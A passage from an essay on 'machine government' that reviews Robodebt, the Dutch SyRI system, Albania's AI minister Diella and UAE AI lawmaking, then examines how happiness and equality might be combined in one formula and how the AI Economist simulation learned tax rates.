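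Most of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern people rather than software, including training for government lawyers, consultation with front-line staff, and a rule that officials who leave legal advice in draft must record why. Two deal with automated decisions. The commission wanted a clear way to seek review, an explanation in plain language, published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. A machine government could meet most of these demands, but nobody could make it act on the auditors' findings.

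Responsibility proved hard to assign. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC)'s *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two former public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for misleading the cabinet, but the NACC concluded that he had relied on his department's advice. The NACC referred nobody for prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that all 39 witnesses were heard in private, so the public could not judge their accounts.

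### SyRI in the Netherlands

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) listed people who might be committing fraud, and officials then decided whom to investigate. Its role was narrower than Robodebt's because it did not determine that anyone owed money.

The law let the government combine 17 kinds of records, including data on work, tax, benefits, housing, education, debts and health insurance. A city and several national agencies would agree on a project in a particular area and ask the minister to run the system there. A separate body replaced people's names with codes and compared their records with a risk model, a set of signs the government associated with fraud. For instance, a man might claim a benefit for people who live alone while another agency's records placed a second adult at his address. If the comparison suggested fraud, the body restored his name and passed his file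 to government analysts for further review. The process ended in "risk alerts" (Asser Institute, 2020).

SyRI was meant to catch fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. That is a reasonable goal, and somewhat related to equality, since honest claimants gain nothing when their neighbours cheat. People could also overrule the system at several points. Analysts could discard a match, and an inspector could visit a claimant and learn that a second adult had moved out of his home.

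These safeguards were weaker than they sound. A government can argue that the European limits on fully automated decisions don't apply to a system like SyRI, because an official takes the last step. The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020) calls this the "human in the loop" loophole. The official may be free to ignore the alert, but she would not have looked at the man's file without it.

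The law did not oblige the government to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so it is hard to know exactly who they were. Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, reports that the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods. *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*, from Human Rights Pulse, claims that it exclusively targeted people with low incomes and minorities. That claim may be too strong, since it comes from an advocacy site. But even with a perfect risk model, the choice of area would skew the results, because the government would catch cheats only where it looked. The statistics would then seem to confirm that it had searched in the right place, as they can when police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than others.

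The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI's searches had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud.

A group of civil society organisations sued the state. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief supporting them. The American Society of International Law quotes his warning about threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society". On 5 February 2020 the court ruled against the government. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) bases the decision on Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these only under a law and only as far as a democratic society needs for a purpose such as its economic well-being.

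The court accepted that fighting fraud was such a purpose and that the state could use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion, because people outside the government could not see or check enough of what the system did. The state had kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it, so the judges could not verify its assurances that the model was sound and did not discriminate. They found a real risk of discrimination that they could not rule out, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

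The legislation therefore had no binding force (Dommering, 2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*), and the government did not appeal. Dutch courts usually cannot strike down an act of parliament for breaching the national constitution, but they can set one aside for breaching a treaty. The plaintiffs won because the Netherlands had bound itself to a standard that its officials did not control. The government remained interested in the method after the ruling, and parliament has since passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

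### Diella in Albania

Robodebt and SyRI had real effects, though they received very little publicity at the start. It is hard to tell whether Albania's Diella, which has received a great deal of publicity, has affected how the state spends money.

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models. It answered questions and directed people to the right form. A later version spoke with the voice of the actress Anila Bisha and showed her likeness in traditional dress. By mid-2025 it had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, though the website's older software still produced them.

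In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. Tenders had long been a source of scandal in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the union wants to see less corruption first. In an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, while Albania is a country of cousins. Smith makes the same argument in terms of agency costs.

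Diella had less legal authority than the announcement suggested. A presidential decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, so he held the legal authority over Diella and could presumably change it, overrule it or switch it off. The government did not explain at the time how people would supervise the system or what would prevent someone from manipulating it.

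On 18 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, played parliament a video in which the avatar of Diella, his AI minister, said it had not come to replace people. The opposition protested, the session ended after 25 minutes, and 82 members of the governing party approved the new government without the usual debate. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants for members of parliament.

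There is no widely known case of Diella awarding a contract by itself. The government planned to transfer procurement to it gradually, which could mean anything from checking that bidders attached the right documents to choosing the winner. Reports from its first year are mostly about other matters.

One of those matters is Diella's use of Bisha's face. Bisha had agreed to let the state use her image on e-Albania under a contract that expired at the end of 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. She says she never agreed to become a minister. She sued the government for €1 million and complained that people were harassing her and calling her Diella in the street. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the question in court. In early 2026 an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend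 Diella immediately but let the case go ahead.

In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI anti-corruption minister, Diella, was under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Months earlier, Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Sula's claim is a journalist's accusation, not a court finding, and the investigation of AKSHI is not evidence that anyone tampered with the software.

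Rama still supports the project. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). This is a smaller claim than the one he made a year earlier. A chatbot that helps people find forms makes services more accessible, but it doesn't need a cabinet post to do so.

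Whatever the investigators find, the case shows a problem with Rama's argument about cousins, because the people who maintain Diella have cousins even though Diella does not. Suppose an official writes into the tender for a town's new bridge that bidders must have built three bridges of the same type in the past five years, knowing that only his cousin's firm has. Software could then score every bid correctly and still give the cousin the contract.

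### Happiness and lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to the proposal on paper because its government has pursued both happiness and AI as official policies, though it has not combined them into one directive.

The happiness programme came first, beginning in 2014 when Dubai, one of the seven United Arab Emirates, introduced a "Happiness Meter". After using a public service, people could press a happy, neutral or unhappy face on a screen, and officials could follow the results across the city. In 2016 the federal government appointed Ohood Al Roumi as minister of state for happiness, and departments began appointing their own happiness officers. In a 2020 reshuffle, the government gave her a different job and ended the separate post.

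The meter is useful for finding badly run offices. It measures satisfaction with the service a person has just received, whereas Bhutan's happiness index is based on questions about many parts of people's lives. A man could press the happy face because a clerk renewed his residence permit quickly, then go home to a job he hated. The cleaner who lost her benefit might press it too, if the clerk who told her was kind.

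The plan for lawmaking dates from April 2025, when the UAE cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The government wanted AI to draft new laws and to review and amend old ones, using a database that would link each law to court rulings and public services. It expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In January 2026 the government launched a white paper in Davos that gives more detail. *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes a "digital twin", a computer model of all the country's regulations. It would follow changes in real time, simulate a law's effect on the economy and society, propose amendments, and have links to enforcement and the courts.

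This resembles O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation on a national scale, and its links to enforcement make it similar to Chen's network. But Nandkeolyar explains in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that, under the white paper, AI would assist and human judgement would be the final authority.

In June 2025 the UAE's vice-president and prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. A Cabinet AI Adviser followed in September 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) presents it as a way to make decisions faster and more accurate, and TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making* adds that it is meant to speed up the study of projects. In Bostrom's terms it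 is an oracle, since the ministers receive its answers and then decide.

Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* says that in April 2026 the UAE cabinet aimed to move half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. In June it approved a single authority for AI, data and digital government that reports to the cabinet, but the country still had no general law on AI.

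The lawmaking system seems to be unfinished. On 20 November 2026, in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that the government was working to develop it. Five days later, The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported another platform. There is no public evaluation of whether AI has made the country's laws better, and producing them 70 per cent sooner would not show that it had.

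The white paper's promise of human authority also means something different in the Emirates than in Australia. Hereditary rulers hold most political power, and the partly elected national council is mainly advisory. If the AI proposes a harsh amendment and the cabinet accepts it, voters cannot remove the cabinet. An efficient AI assistant could strengthen such a government without making it accountable to anyone new.

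### Where the decisions went

These systems moved human discretion in government to people the public was less likely to meet, although Robodebt and Diella appeared to remove it altogether. Before Robodebt, a member of staff could look at the student's file, notice that his job had ended in December and close the case. Under Robodebt, officials who had never seen his file decided once, for everyone, that an average would count as evidence, and the software applied that decision hundreds of thousands of times. Staff shortages had limited how many mistakes the old system could make.

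In the Netherlands, the important choices were which signs counted as suspicious and which neighbourhoods to search, and the inspector at the door had made neither. In Albania, much would depend on who writes the tender conditions and who maintains the software. The Emirati cabinet may reject any amendment the system proposes, but ministers facing a long list of amendments will probably rely on the officials who decide which ones to show them, and on whoever defined a good result for the model.

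Some of the work also fell to the people with the least time and money to do it. Income averaging cost the Australian government little partly because the student had to search for his old payslips, and a frightened person who could not find them might pay.

Advocates of machine government can reasonably reply that none of these cases tests their proposal. Robodebt divided one number by another on the orders of ministers who wanted savings. A system that could read every payslip and had been told to make people happy and treat them equally would have no budget target to meet and no reason to ignore inconvenient legal advice. Bartlett could even count Robodebt as evidence for his side, since vested interests and careless reasoning caused most of the damage. Among the other cases, SyRI only made suggestions, Diella may have decided nothing, and the Emirati lawmaking system is still under construction.

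The reply is right that these cases cannot show that a capable machine would govern badly, but the successes of crude systems under human control cannot show that it would govern well either. A bail program that predicts missed court dates better than judges do is also a limited tool that people designed for one purpose.

The reply also does not settle who would install the better machine, a difficulty that Smith admits. Ministers and officials much like those who ran Robodebt might write "happiness" into the directive and then measure it by something convenient, such as smiling faces.

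Even a more intelligent machine might need correction from people who do not share its goals. The people who stopped Robodebt and SyRI worked outside the systems and had different aims. Amato wanted her own debt cancelled, and the Dutch plaintiffs cared more about privacy than about catching fraud. An advocate can fairly answer that outsiders took four years to stop Robodebt, and that a good machine would have noticed the many complaints within weeks. But the machine would also have to treat those complaints as a sign that it might be wrong, even though every false debt that somebody paid looked like a success when measured by its effect on the Australian budget.

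## Can happiness and equality be put into one formula?

Robodebt was meant to save money, but a machine government would have to judge its policies by happiness and equality. Its designers would first have to decide how to measure each as a number and how much of one is worth giving up for some of the other. Because the directive is fixed, they could not correct these choices later.

### What counts as happiness

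Writers use "happiness" to mean at least three things. Pleasure is how good a person feels from one moment to the next. Life satisfaction is how she rates her life as a whole when a survey asks. Economists often favour preference satisfaction, which counts a person as better off when the world is closer to how she wants it, whatever she feels.

A woman who gives up a year to nurse her dying father may feel wretched most days, yet rate her life highly and not want to be anywhere else. A machine that maximised her pleasure might move him to a hospital, while one that followed her preferences would let her keep nursing him.

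The American philosopher Robert Nozick tested the idea that only feelings matter in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel rather than just feel as if they had.

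A government that maximised pleasure would have good reason to build the tanks. Maximising life satisfaction wouldn't prevent this, because the woman in the tank rates her life highly, since she believes she has written her novel. Satisfying her preferences would protect her, but only if the machine used the preferences she had before it put her in.

People's preferences are less clear than Nozick assumed. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. Roughly half chose to stay. Reluctance to plug in may therefore come partly from attachment to the life people already have. If a government asked people which life they wanted, their answer would depend on when it asked.

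Preferences have other defects as a measure. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to recover. If she recovers years later and he never hears of it, he has got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe his own life has gone better. Some people also want their neighbours to do badly. The designers would have to exclude some preferences, and they could not use a survey to decide which.

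### Equal in what respect

Suppose the cleaner from the benefit office has a colleague who uses a wheelchair. Under equal treatment, both women get the same benefits under the same rules. Under equal opportunity, they have the same chance of promotion to supervisor, which may require a ramp, but whoever gets the job can earn much more. Under equal resources, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it, the disability is a shortage that the state should partly make up, so the colleague receives more money. Equal happiness depends only on how the two women feel. If the colleague is cheerful and the cleaner is gloomy, the money for the ramp goes to the cleaner.

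Dworkin objected to equal happiness because some people have expensive tastes. A man who is miserable without champagne would have a claim on people who are content with beer. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", the economist Amartya Sen argued that adding up happiness can be worse. If a woman gets less enjoyment from each pound because of a disability, total happiness is highest when her money goes to somebody else.

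The directive's instruction to treat people equally sounds most like equal treatment, but equal treatment can also be measured in competing ways, as the dispute over COMPAS scores showed. Designers who wanted one formula would probably equalise happiness, because they would already be measuring it.

### Four people and three policies

Suppose a government with four citizens must choose one of three policies and knows how happy each citizen would be under each policy, on a scale from 0 to 10.

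| Policy | Scores | Total | Lowest score | Gini coefficient | Mean × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 3 | 30 | 3 | 0.15 | 6.38 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 6.00 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 5 | 29 | 5 | 0.078 | 6.69 |

Adding up the scores puts A first. Maximin, the rule Hibbard chose in 2005, puts B first because nobody there falls below 6. Multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient puts C first. Each rule is a reasonable, or at least common, way to combine happiness with concern for the people who have less of it, and the directive's wording doesn't determine which to use.

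The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing everyone with everyone else:

Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs) / (number of people × total score)

Four people make six pairs. Under A, three pairs differ by 6 points and the other three not at all, so the differences add up to 18. Dividing 18 by 120 (4 × 30) gives 0.15, and reducing the mean of 7.5 by 15% gives about 6.38. Under C, the differences add up to 9, and dividing 9 by 116 (4 × 29) gives about 0.078, which reduces the mean of 7.25 only to about 6.69. Under B, all four scores are the same, so the mean stays at 6.

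Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, proposed this rule for comparing incomes, and applying it to happiness goes beyond that proposal. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank text, describes the result as an inequality-adjusted mean. The AI Economist, the tax program that Sætra mentions, maximised a closely related measure.

For four people, the rule is equivalent to multiplying the lowest score by 7, the next by 5, the next by 3 and the highest by 1, then dividing the sum by 16. A point of happiness for the worst-off person therefore counts seven times as much as a point for the best-off, a ratio that doesn't follow from the idea of equality.

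A designer who disagreed could multiply the Gini coefficient by some number *k*:

score = mean × (1 − *k* × Gini)

Sen's rule sets *k* at 1. Policy A ranks first if *k* is below about 0.44, C if it is between 0.44 and 2.22, and B if it is above 2.22. The same formula can therefore rank any of the three policies first, depending on the value somebody picks for *k*.

### Making some people worse off and nobody better

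Under a policy D, everyone would score 3. Compared with A, three people would lose 6 points each and the fourth would gain nothing, but D is perfectly equal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems forced to say that D is better than A in one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. In one of his examples, some people are blind, and an egalitarian would have to see something good in blinding everyone else.

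The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion and thinks it does little harm. He argues that D can be better than A in one respect and still be far worse overall, and that fairness may matter even when it benefits nobody. Parfit was more drawn to what he called the priority view, which gives extra weight to helping people who are badly off and no weight to equality as such. On this view, D is not better than A in any respect. The curve in Hibbard's 2014 design works the same way.

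Temkin's answer works for a person who can weigh equality against other things. A machine has to take the weights from its formula, and too high a *k* would make it level down. Suppose one of the people at 8 under C could rise to 9 without making anyone else less happy. Under Sen's rule, this is a small improvement. If *k* is above 1.33, it is a loss under the formula, because the extra inequality outweighs the extra happiness, and the machine would prevent it. A designer who wanted B would need a *k* above 2.22, and would probably not notice that it also has this effect.

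### Recording a 9 as 8.5

These sums all count the step from 8 to 9 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Suppose instead that people who answer 9 are only half a point happier than people who answer 8, so the government's statisticians record every 9 as 8.5. The answers stay in the same order and nobody's life changes, but the total for A falls from 30 to 28.5 while C stays at 29, so C now has the highest total.

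Sen's rule gives the same result after that change, but not after every change that keeps the answers in order. Recording each 5 as 4.2, for example, lowers C's score to 6.34, just below A's 6.38.

Maximin avoids this problem because it depends only on which score is lowest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) points out that ranking by the median, the score of the person in the middle, avoids it too. The median ranks A first, and would still do so if the fourth person's score fell from 3 to 0. Both rules are stable because each uses the score at a single position, lowest or middle, and ignores the rest.

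Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, criticize happiness research in general because the spacing between survey answers is unknown. Many surveys offer only three answers, such as very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. In one town, everyone might be pretty happy, while in another, half the people are very happy and half are not too happy. Scoring the answers 3, 2 and 1 gives both towns the same average. If "very happy" is really worth 4, the second town is happier on average, but if "not too happy" is really worth 0 instead, the first one is. Economists often assume that underlying happiness follows a bell curve, but Bond and Lang show that this settles which group is happier only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both.

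They reversed the standard result in each of nine areas of research by re-spacing the happiness scale in ways they considered plausible. Their tests also suggested that different groups use the scale differently. A companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, concludes that findings on marriage, children, disability and the ranking of countries depend heavily on beliefs about how happiness is distributed, or on the choice of social welfare function.

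### Whether people use the scale evenly

Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used the scale very unevenly. The philosopher Michael Plant points out in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024) that they don't show people do this. He thinks survey respondents want the reader to understand them, and that the sensible way to achieve this is to use equal steps and assume others will too.

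Plant also cites a study in which people rated their own height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and the ratings rose almost in proportion to their measured height. In another, people placed words such as "bad", "not bad" and "good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and spaced them roughly evenly. The height study is only indirect evidence about happiness ratings, because people can see how tall others are but not how happy they are.

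Random differences between people tend to cancel out in a large survey, but a shared habit would not. If Finns were generally more willing than Italians to call a decent life an 8, asking more Finns would not remove the error. Plant thinks differences between people are the most credible of the sceptics' worries, but expects them to be small. At worst, he says, researchers might have to conclude that women are happier than men, contrary to what current studies suggest, and slightly change the ranking of countries.

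Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) reached a similar view in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, finding that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables in German data.

Kaiser and Lepinteur have since tested this much more thoroughly. They asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to drag the numbers along a line until the gaps between them matched what they had meant. The researchers scored each response from 0 (equal gaps) to 1 (a single jump). The average was about 0.17, and very few people scored above 0.5. About a third said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

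By this measure, recording every 9 as 8.5 scores only about 0.07, and recording every 5 as 4.2 scores about 0.12. So changes that reverse the choice between A and C are smaller than the average respondent's unevenness. In a country of millions, individual differences in spacing would partly cancel out, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that they were mostly unrelated to people's background. But policies are often as close together as A and C, and then even a slight unevenness shared by many respondents could change which one is chosen.

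They also repeated the calculations in 73 published papers, which contained more than 28,000 estimates of how various factors relate to wellbeing. They could reverse the sign of about 25 per cent of the estimates by allowing a plausible amount of unevenness in the spacing of answers, and about 60 per cent by allowing any spacing that kept the answers in order. The papers' main findings were harder to reverse, and plausible spacing almost never reversed the statistically significant ones. We can safely say, for example, that unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives.

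The size of unemployment's effect on happiness is uncertain. In American data with more than 1.2 million responses, if the steps on the happiness scale are assumed to be equally spaced, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year more to make up for being unemployed. With plausible uneven spacing, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. That range is precise enough for research into whether unemployment is bad for people, but having a machine choose between a jobs programme and a tax cut requires the figure itself.

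The usual argument that happiness and equality go together has the same weakness. Studies tend to find that an extra pound raises a poor person's reported satisfaction more than a rich person's, so moving money from rich to poor should increase the total. As Kaiser and Lepinteur note, the economist Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2008 that uneven use of the scale can distort estimates of how satisfaction rises with income. If the steps near the top are larger than they look, a rich person who moves from 8 to 9 may gain more than the one point recorded. The poor person's gain would probably still be larger, but the machine would have to know how much larger before it could set a tax.

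### Arrow's theorem

Designers who distrusted the scores might ask people to rank the policies instead. The American economist Kenneth Arrow found a limit to this approach in 1951. He considered rules that turn everyone's ranking of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. In the later and simpler statement of his theorem, such a rule has to meet four conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
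- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Majority voting, for example, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose one voter ranks three parks in the order North, South, East, a second ranks them South, East, North, and a third ranks them East, North, South. Two of the three voters prefer North to South, two prefer South to East, and two prefer East to North. Giving points for first, second and third place avoids the circle but breaks the third condition, because voters' opinions of East can then decide whether North beats South.

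Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one policy to another. In the example of the four citizens, three rank the policies A, C, B and the fourth ranks them B, C, A. Her ballot would look the same if she scored 8.7 under A, 8.8 under C and 8.9 under B. A government that saw only the ballots could not tell whether she would be miserable under A or almost as happy as under B.

Comparing happiness between people removes the impossibility. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences on a private scale is not enough, because the government still couldn't weigh one person's loss against another's gain. It can use maximin if it can tell who is worse off than whom, and it can add up gains and losses if it can compare their sizes across people.

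But somebody then has to make the comparison, and the British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no scientific test can make it. Suppose the fourth citizen is reserved, and each point on her scale stands for twice as much feeling as a point on anyone else's. Counting her scores double gives totals of 33 for A, 30 for B and 34 for C, so C comes first. If the machine counts her scores the same as everyone else's, it will choose A.

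Human governments also make such comparisons, as when they decide that a sick child needs money more than a golf club does, but they usually make them roughly, and voters can object. Under machine government, the comparison would settle every close case. The fourth citizen would find it very hard to appeal, because she could not prove that she suffered more than the machine had calculated.

### Harsanyi's sum and Rawls's reply

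If a machine can compare people's welfare, the economist John Harsanyi offers a reason for it to add that welfare up. In 1953 he asked which society a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A sensible person would choose the one with the highest average welfare. In the example, A gives her an expected score of 7.5, against 7.25 for C and 6 for B, so she chooses A.

Two years later Harsanyi gave an argument that doesn't need the gamble over who one will be. It assumes that every individual, and society as a whole, makes consistent choices under uncertainty, in the sense economists call maximising expected utility. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that society's welfare must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. He thought fairness required the weights to be equal.

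Rawls also has people choose without knowing their place in society, but he doesn't allow them to assume that every place is equally likely. They are choosing once, for life and for their descendants, and he thinks they would refuse to risk an intolerable position for a better average. Unlike Hibbard, he applies maximin to things such as income and opportunities rather than to happiness, partly to avoid measuring how satisfied people are.

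Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is an absurd guide to life. Someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane from New York might crash. This is a good objection to maximin as a general rule, but a person can sensibly take small risks every day and still refuse to gamble her whole life on one draw.

Harsanyi's theorem also has less to do with happiness than it first seems to. His utilities are numbers that describe how people choose between gambles, and Sen objected that they need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose the chooser dreads ending up at 3 so much that she treats it as 0. The total for A then falls to 27 while C stays at 29, so she picks C and is still doing what Harsanyi recommends. A machine following the theorem would add up some quantity, but its designers would still have to choose that quantity and decide how much extra weight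 to give to misery.

### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness

Bond and Lang would prefer governments to rely on several measures. In Medical Xpress (2019), Lang suggests tracking suicide, life expectancy, illness and environmental damage, and Bond warns that a single summary score is "a really seductive thing". Bhutan uses dozens of measures but combines them into one score.

Bhutan's fourth king began to speak of Gross National Happiness in the 1970s as something more important than national income. Under the 2008 constitution, the state must "strive to promote those conditions that will enable the pursuit of Gross National Happiness". This is much weaker than a directive, because it appears in a list of principles of state policy, separate from the list of rights, and requires the state to provide conditions rather than maximise a quantity.

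The index divides a good life into nine areas, including health, education, living standards, use of time, culture and psychological wellbeing. They carry equal weight and contain 33 indicators between them. Each indicator has a threshold for having enough, such as a certain number of hours of sleep. A person counts as happy if she has enough in about two-thirds of the indicators, by weight. The index is then

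1 − (share of people who are not yet happy × average share of the indicators in which they fall short)

In the 2022 survey, 48.1 per cent of people counted as happy. The other 51.9 per cent fell short, on average, in about 42 per cent of the indicators by weight, so the index was 1 − (0.519 × 0.422), or 0.781. It had been 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

The formula addresses equality by focusing on people below the line. A rich man who becomes richer adds nothing to the index once he has enough, which avoids some of the problems with adding up happiness. But the index also ignores losses above the line. A woman who has enough in 90 per cent of the indicators could drop to 70 per cent without changing the national score. The index also measures what officials and scholars think a good life contains, which can differ from what people want. While the score was rising, large numbers of young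 Bhutanese were leaving to study and work in Australia.

Bhutan's planning body, the Gross National Happiness Commission, applied the idea to policy by having officials score each major proposal on 22 questions about matters such as equity, corruption, stress and pollution. They gave 1 point for a harmful effect, 2 if they were uncertain, 3 for no effect and 4 for a good one. The pass mark was 66, the score of a policy with no effects. By a widely repeated account, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before they went through the questions, and 19 opposed it afterwards. Answering the questions evidently made them consider things they had left out. The process still relied on human judgement, because officials supplied every score and the government could ignore the result. Bhutan dissolved the commission in 2022 and gave its work to other offices.

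Bhutan's goal of happiness faced its hardest test before the country had a happiness index or a written constitution. The south had many Nepali speakers, most of them Hindu, while the northern elite was Buddhist. In 1988 the government held a census in the south and demanded proof, such as a tax receipt, that a family had lived in Bhutan in 1958. It required northern dress in public and removed Nepali from the schools. After protests in 1990, the security forces made mass arrests, and human rights organisations collected accounts of torture and of families who signed "voluntary" migration forms under threat. Around 100,000 people, perhaps a sixth of the population, ended up in camps in Nepal. The government maintained that many were illegal immigrants and that others had left by choice.

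The king who ruled during the expulsions had made happiness the national goal. Blaming the index would be unfair, since it didn't exist yet, and governments without such a goal have expelled minorities too. But the goal didn't protect the southerners, because it didn't specify whose happiness counted. The state decided this through its citizenship law, and the people it excluded were gone by the time researchers began to survey the nation's happiness.

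Expelling the least happy person can improve a formula's score, just as her death could under Hibbard's maximin. If the government in the example chose A and then expelled the citizen who scored 3, the mean would rise from 7.5 to 9 and Sen's measure from 6.38 to 9. Only the total would fall, from 30 to 27, and if she had scored 0, the total would not have changed. A designer could require the machine to keep counting anyone it had ever governed, as Hibbard counted the dead, but the machine would then need reliable information about people in other countries.

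Bhutan's constitution now bans discrimination by race, language or religion, but it keeps the end of 1958 as the cut-off date for citizenship by registration. Most of the refugees eventually settled abroad, mainly in the United States. In 2025 the United States deported some of them to Bhutan. According to press reports, Bhutan soon sent them to the Indian border.

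## Would a machine pursue the formula as it was meant?

Even if the designers agree on a formula for happiness and equality, a machine still has to turn it into taxes, benefits and budgets, and the policies that score best may be ones the designers would have rejected. Since 2020 researchers have built small artificial economies in which a program sets the rules and learns from the resulting score.

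### An economy of wood and stone

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced a program that learns to set taxes. They tested it more widely in a 2021 paper with the same main title.

Four or ten simulated workers live on a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A house uses one piece of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each worker learns to increase its own utility, which rises with coins and falls with labour. Without being assigned jobs, the most skilled workers learn to build and the rest learn to gather and sell materials.

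A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner program sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it shares the revenue equally among the workers. It can see what they own and trade, but not how skilled they are. Its score is equality multiplied by productivity, which here means total income in coins. (In other runs it maximised the workers' utility, with more weight on the poor.)

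The workers learn by trial and error how to do well under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes raise its score once the workers have responded. Training both at once is unstable because each side keeps changing the other's problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers learn without taxes first, then exposed them to almost random tax rates, and only gradually gave the planner control.

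They compared the planner with three alternatives: no tax, a simplified US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula calculates tax rates from the spread of incomes and from how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a very simple economy where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates, which suggests the method works. In the world of wood and stone, the planner scored 12 per cent higher than Saez's formula with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten.

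Saez's formula did worse there because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income even though they never paid the higher rate.

The workers also learned to game the tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This could save tax because the planner's rates did not rise steadily with income. On average they were highest between 39 and 160 coins and low just above that. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent on the rest. Someone who earns 200 coins in each of two years pays 60 each year, or 120 in total. If she earns 400 in one year and nothing in the other, she pays 50 + 30, or 80. The planner's taxes still scored best, because the planner had learned them while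 training with workers who did this. Zheng and colleagues did not see this trick under the US-style tax, where rates rise with income and bunching income into one year means paying more tax.

The first paper reported that the planner's tax had a 16 per cent advantage over Saez's formula among simulated workers. When people played the game online for money, the tax only matched the formula on equality and productivity, though it did better on a measure that favours people with low incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on which social welfare function the researchers choose, and on workers taking only the actions in the model, which do not include emigrating, hiding coins or going on strike.

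### The richest person's last coin

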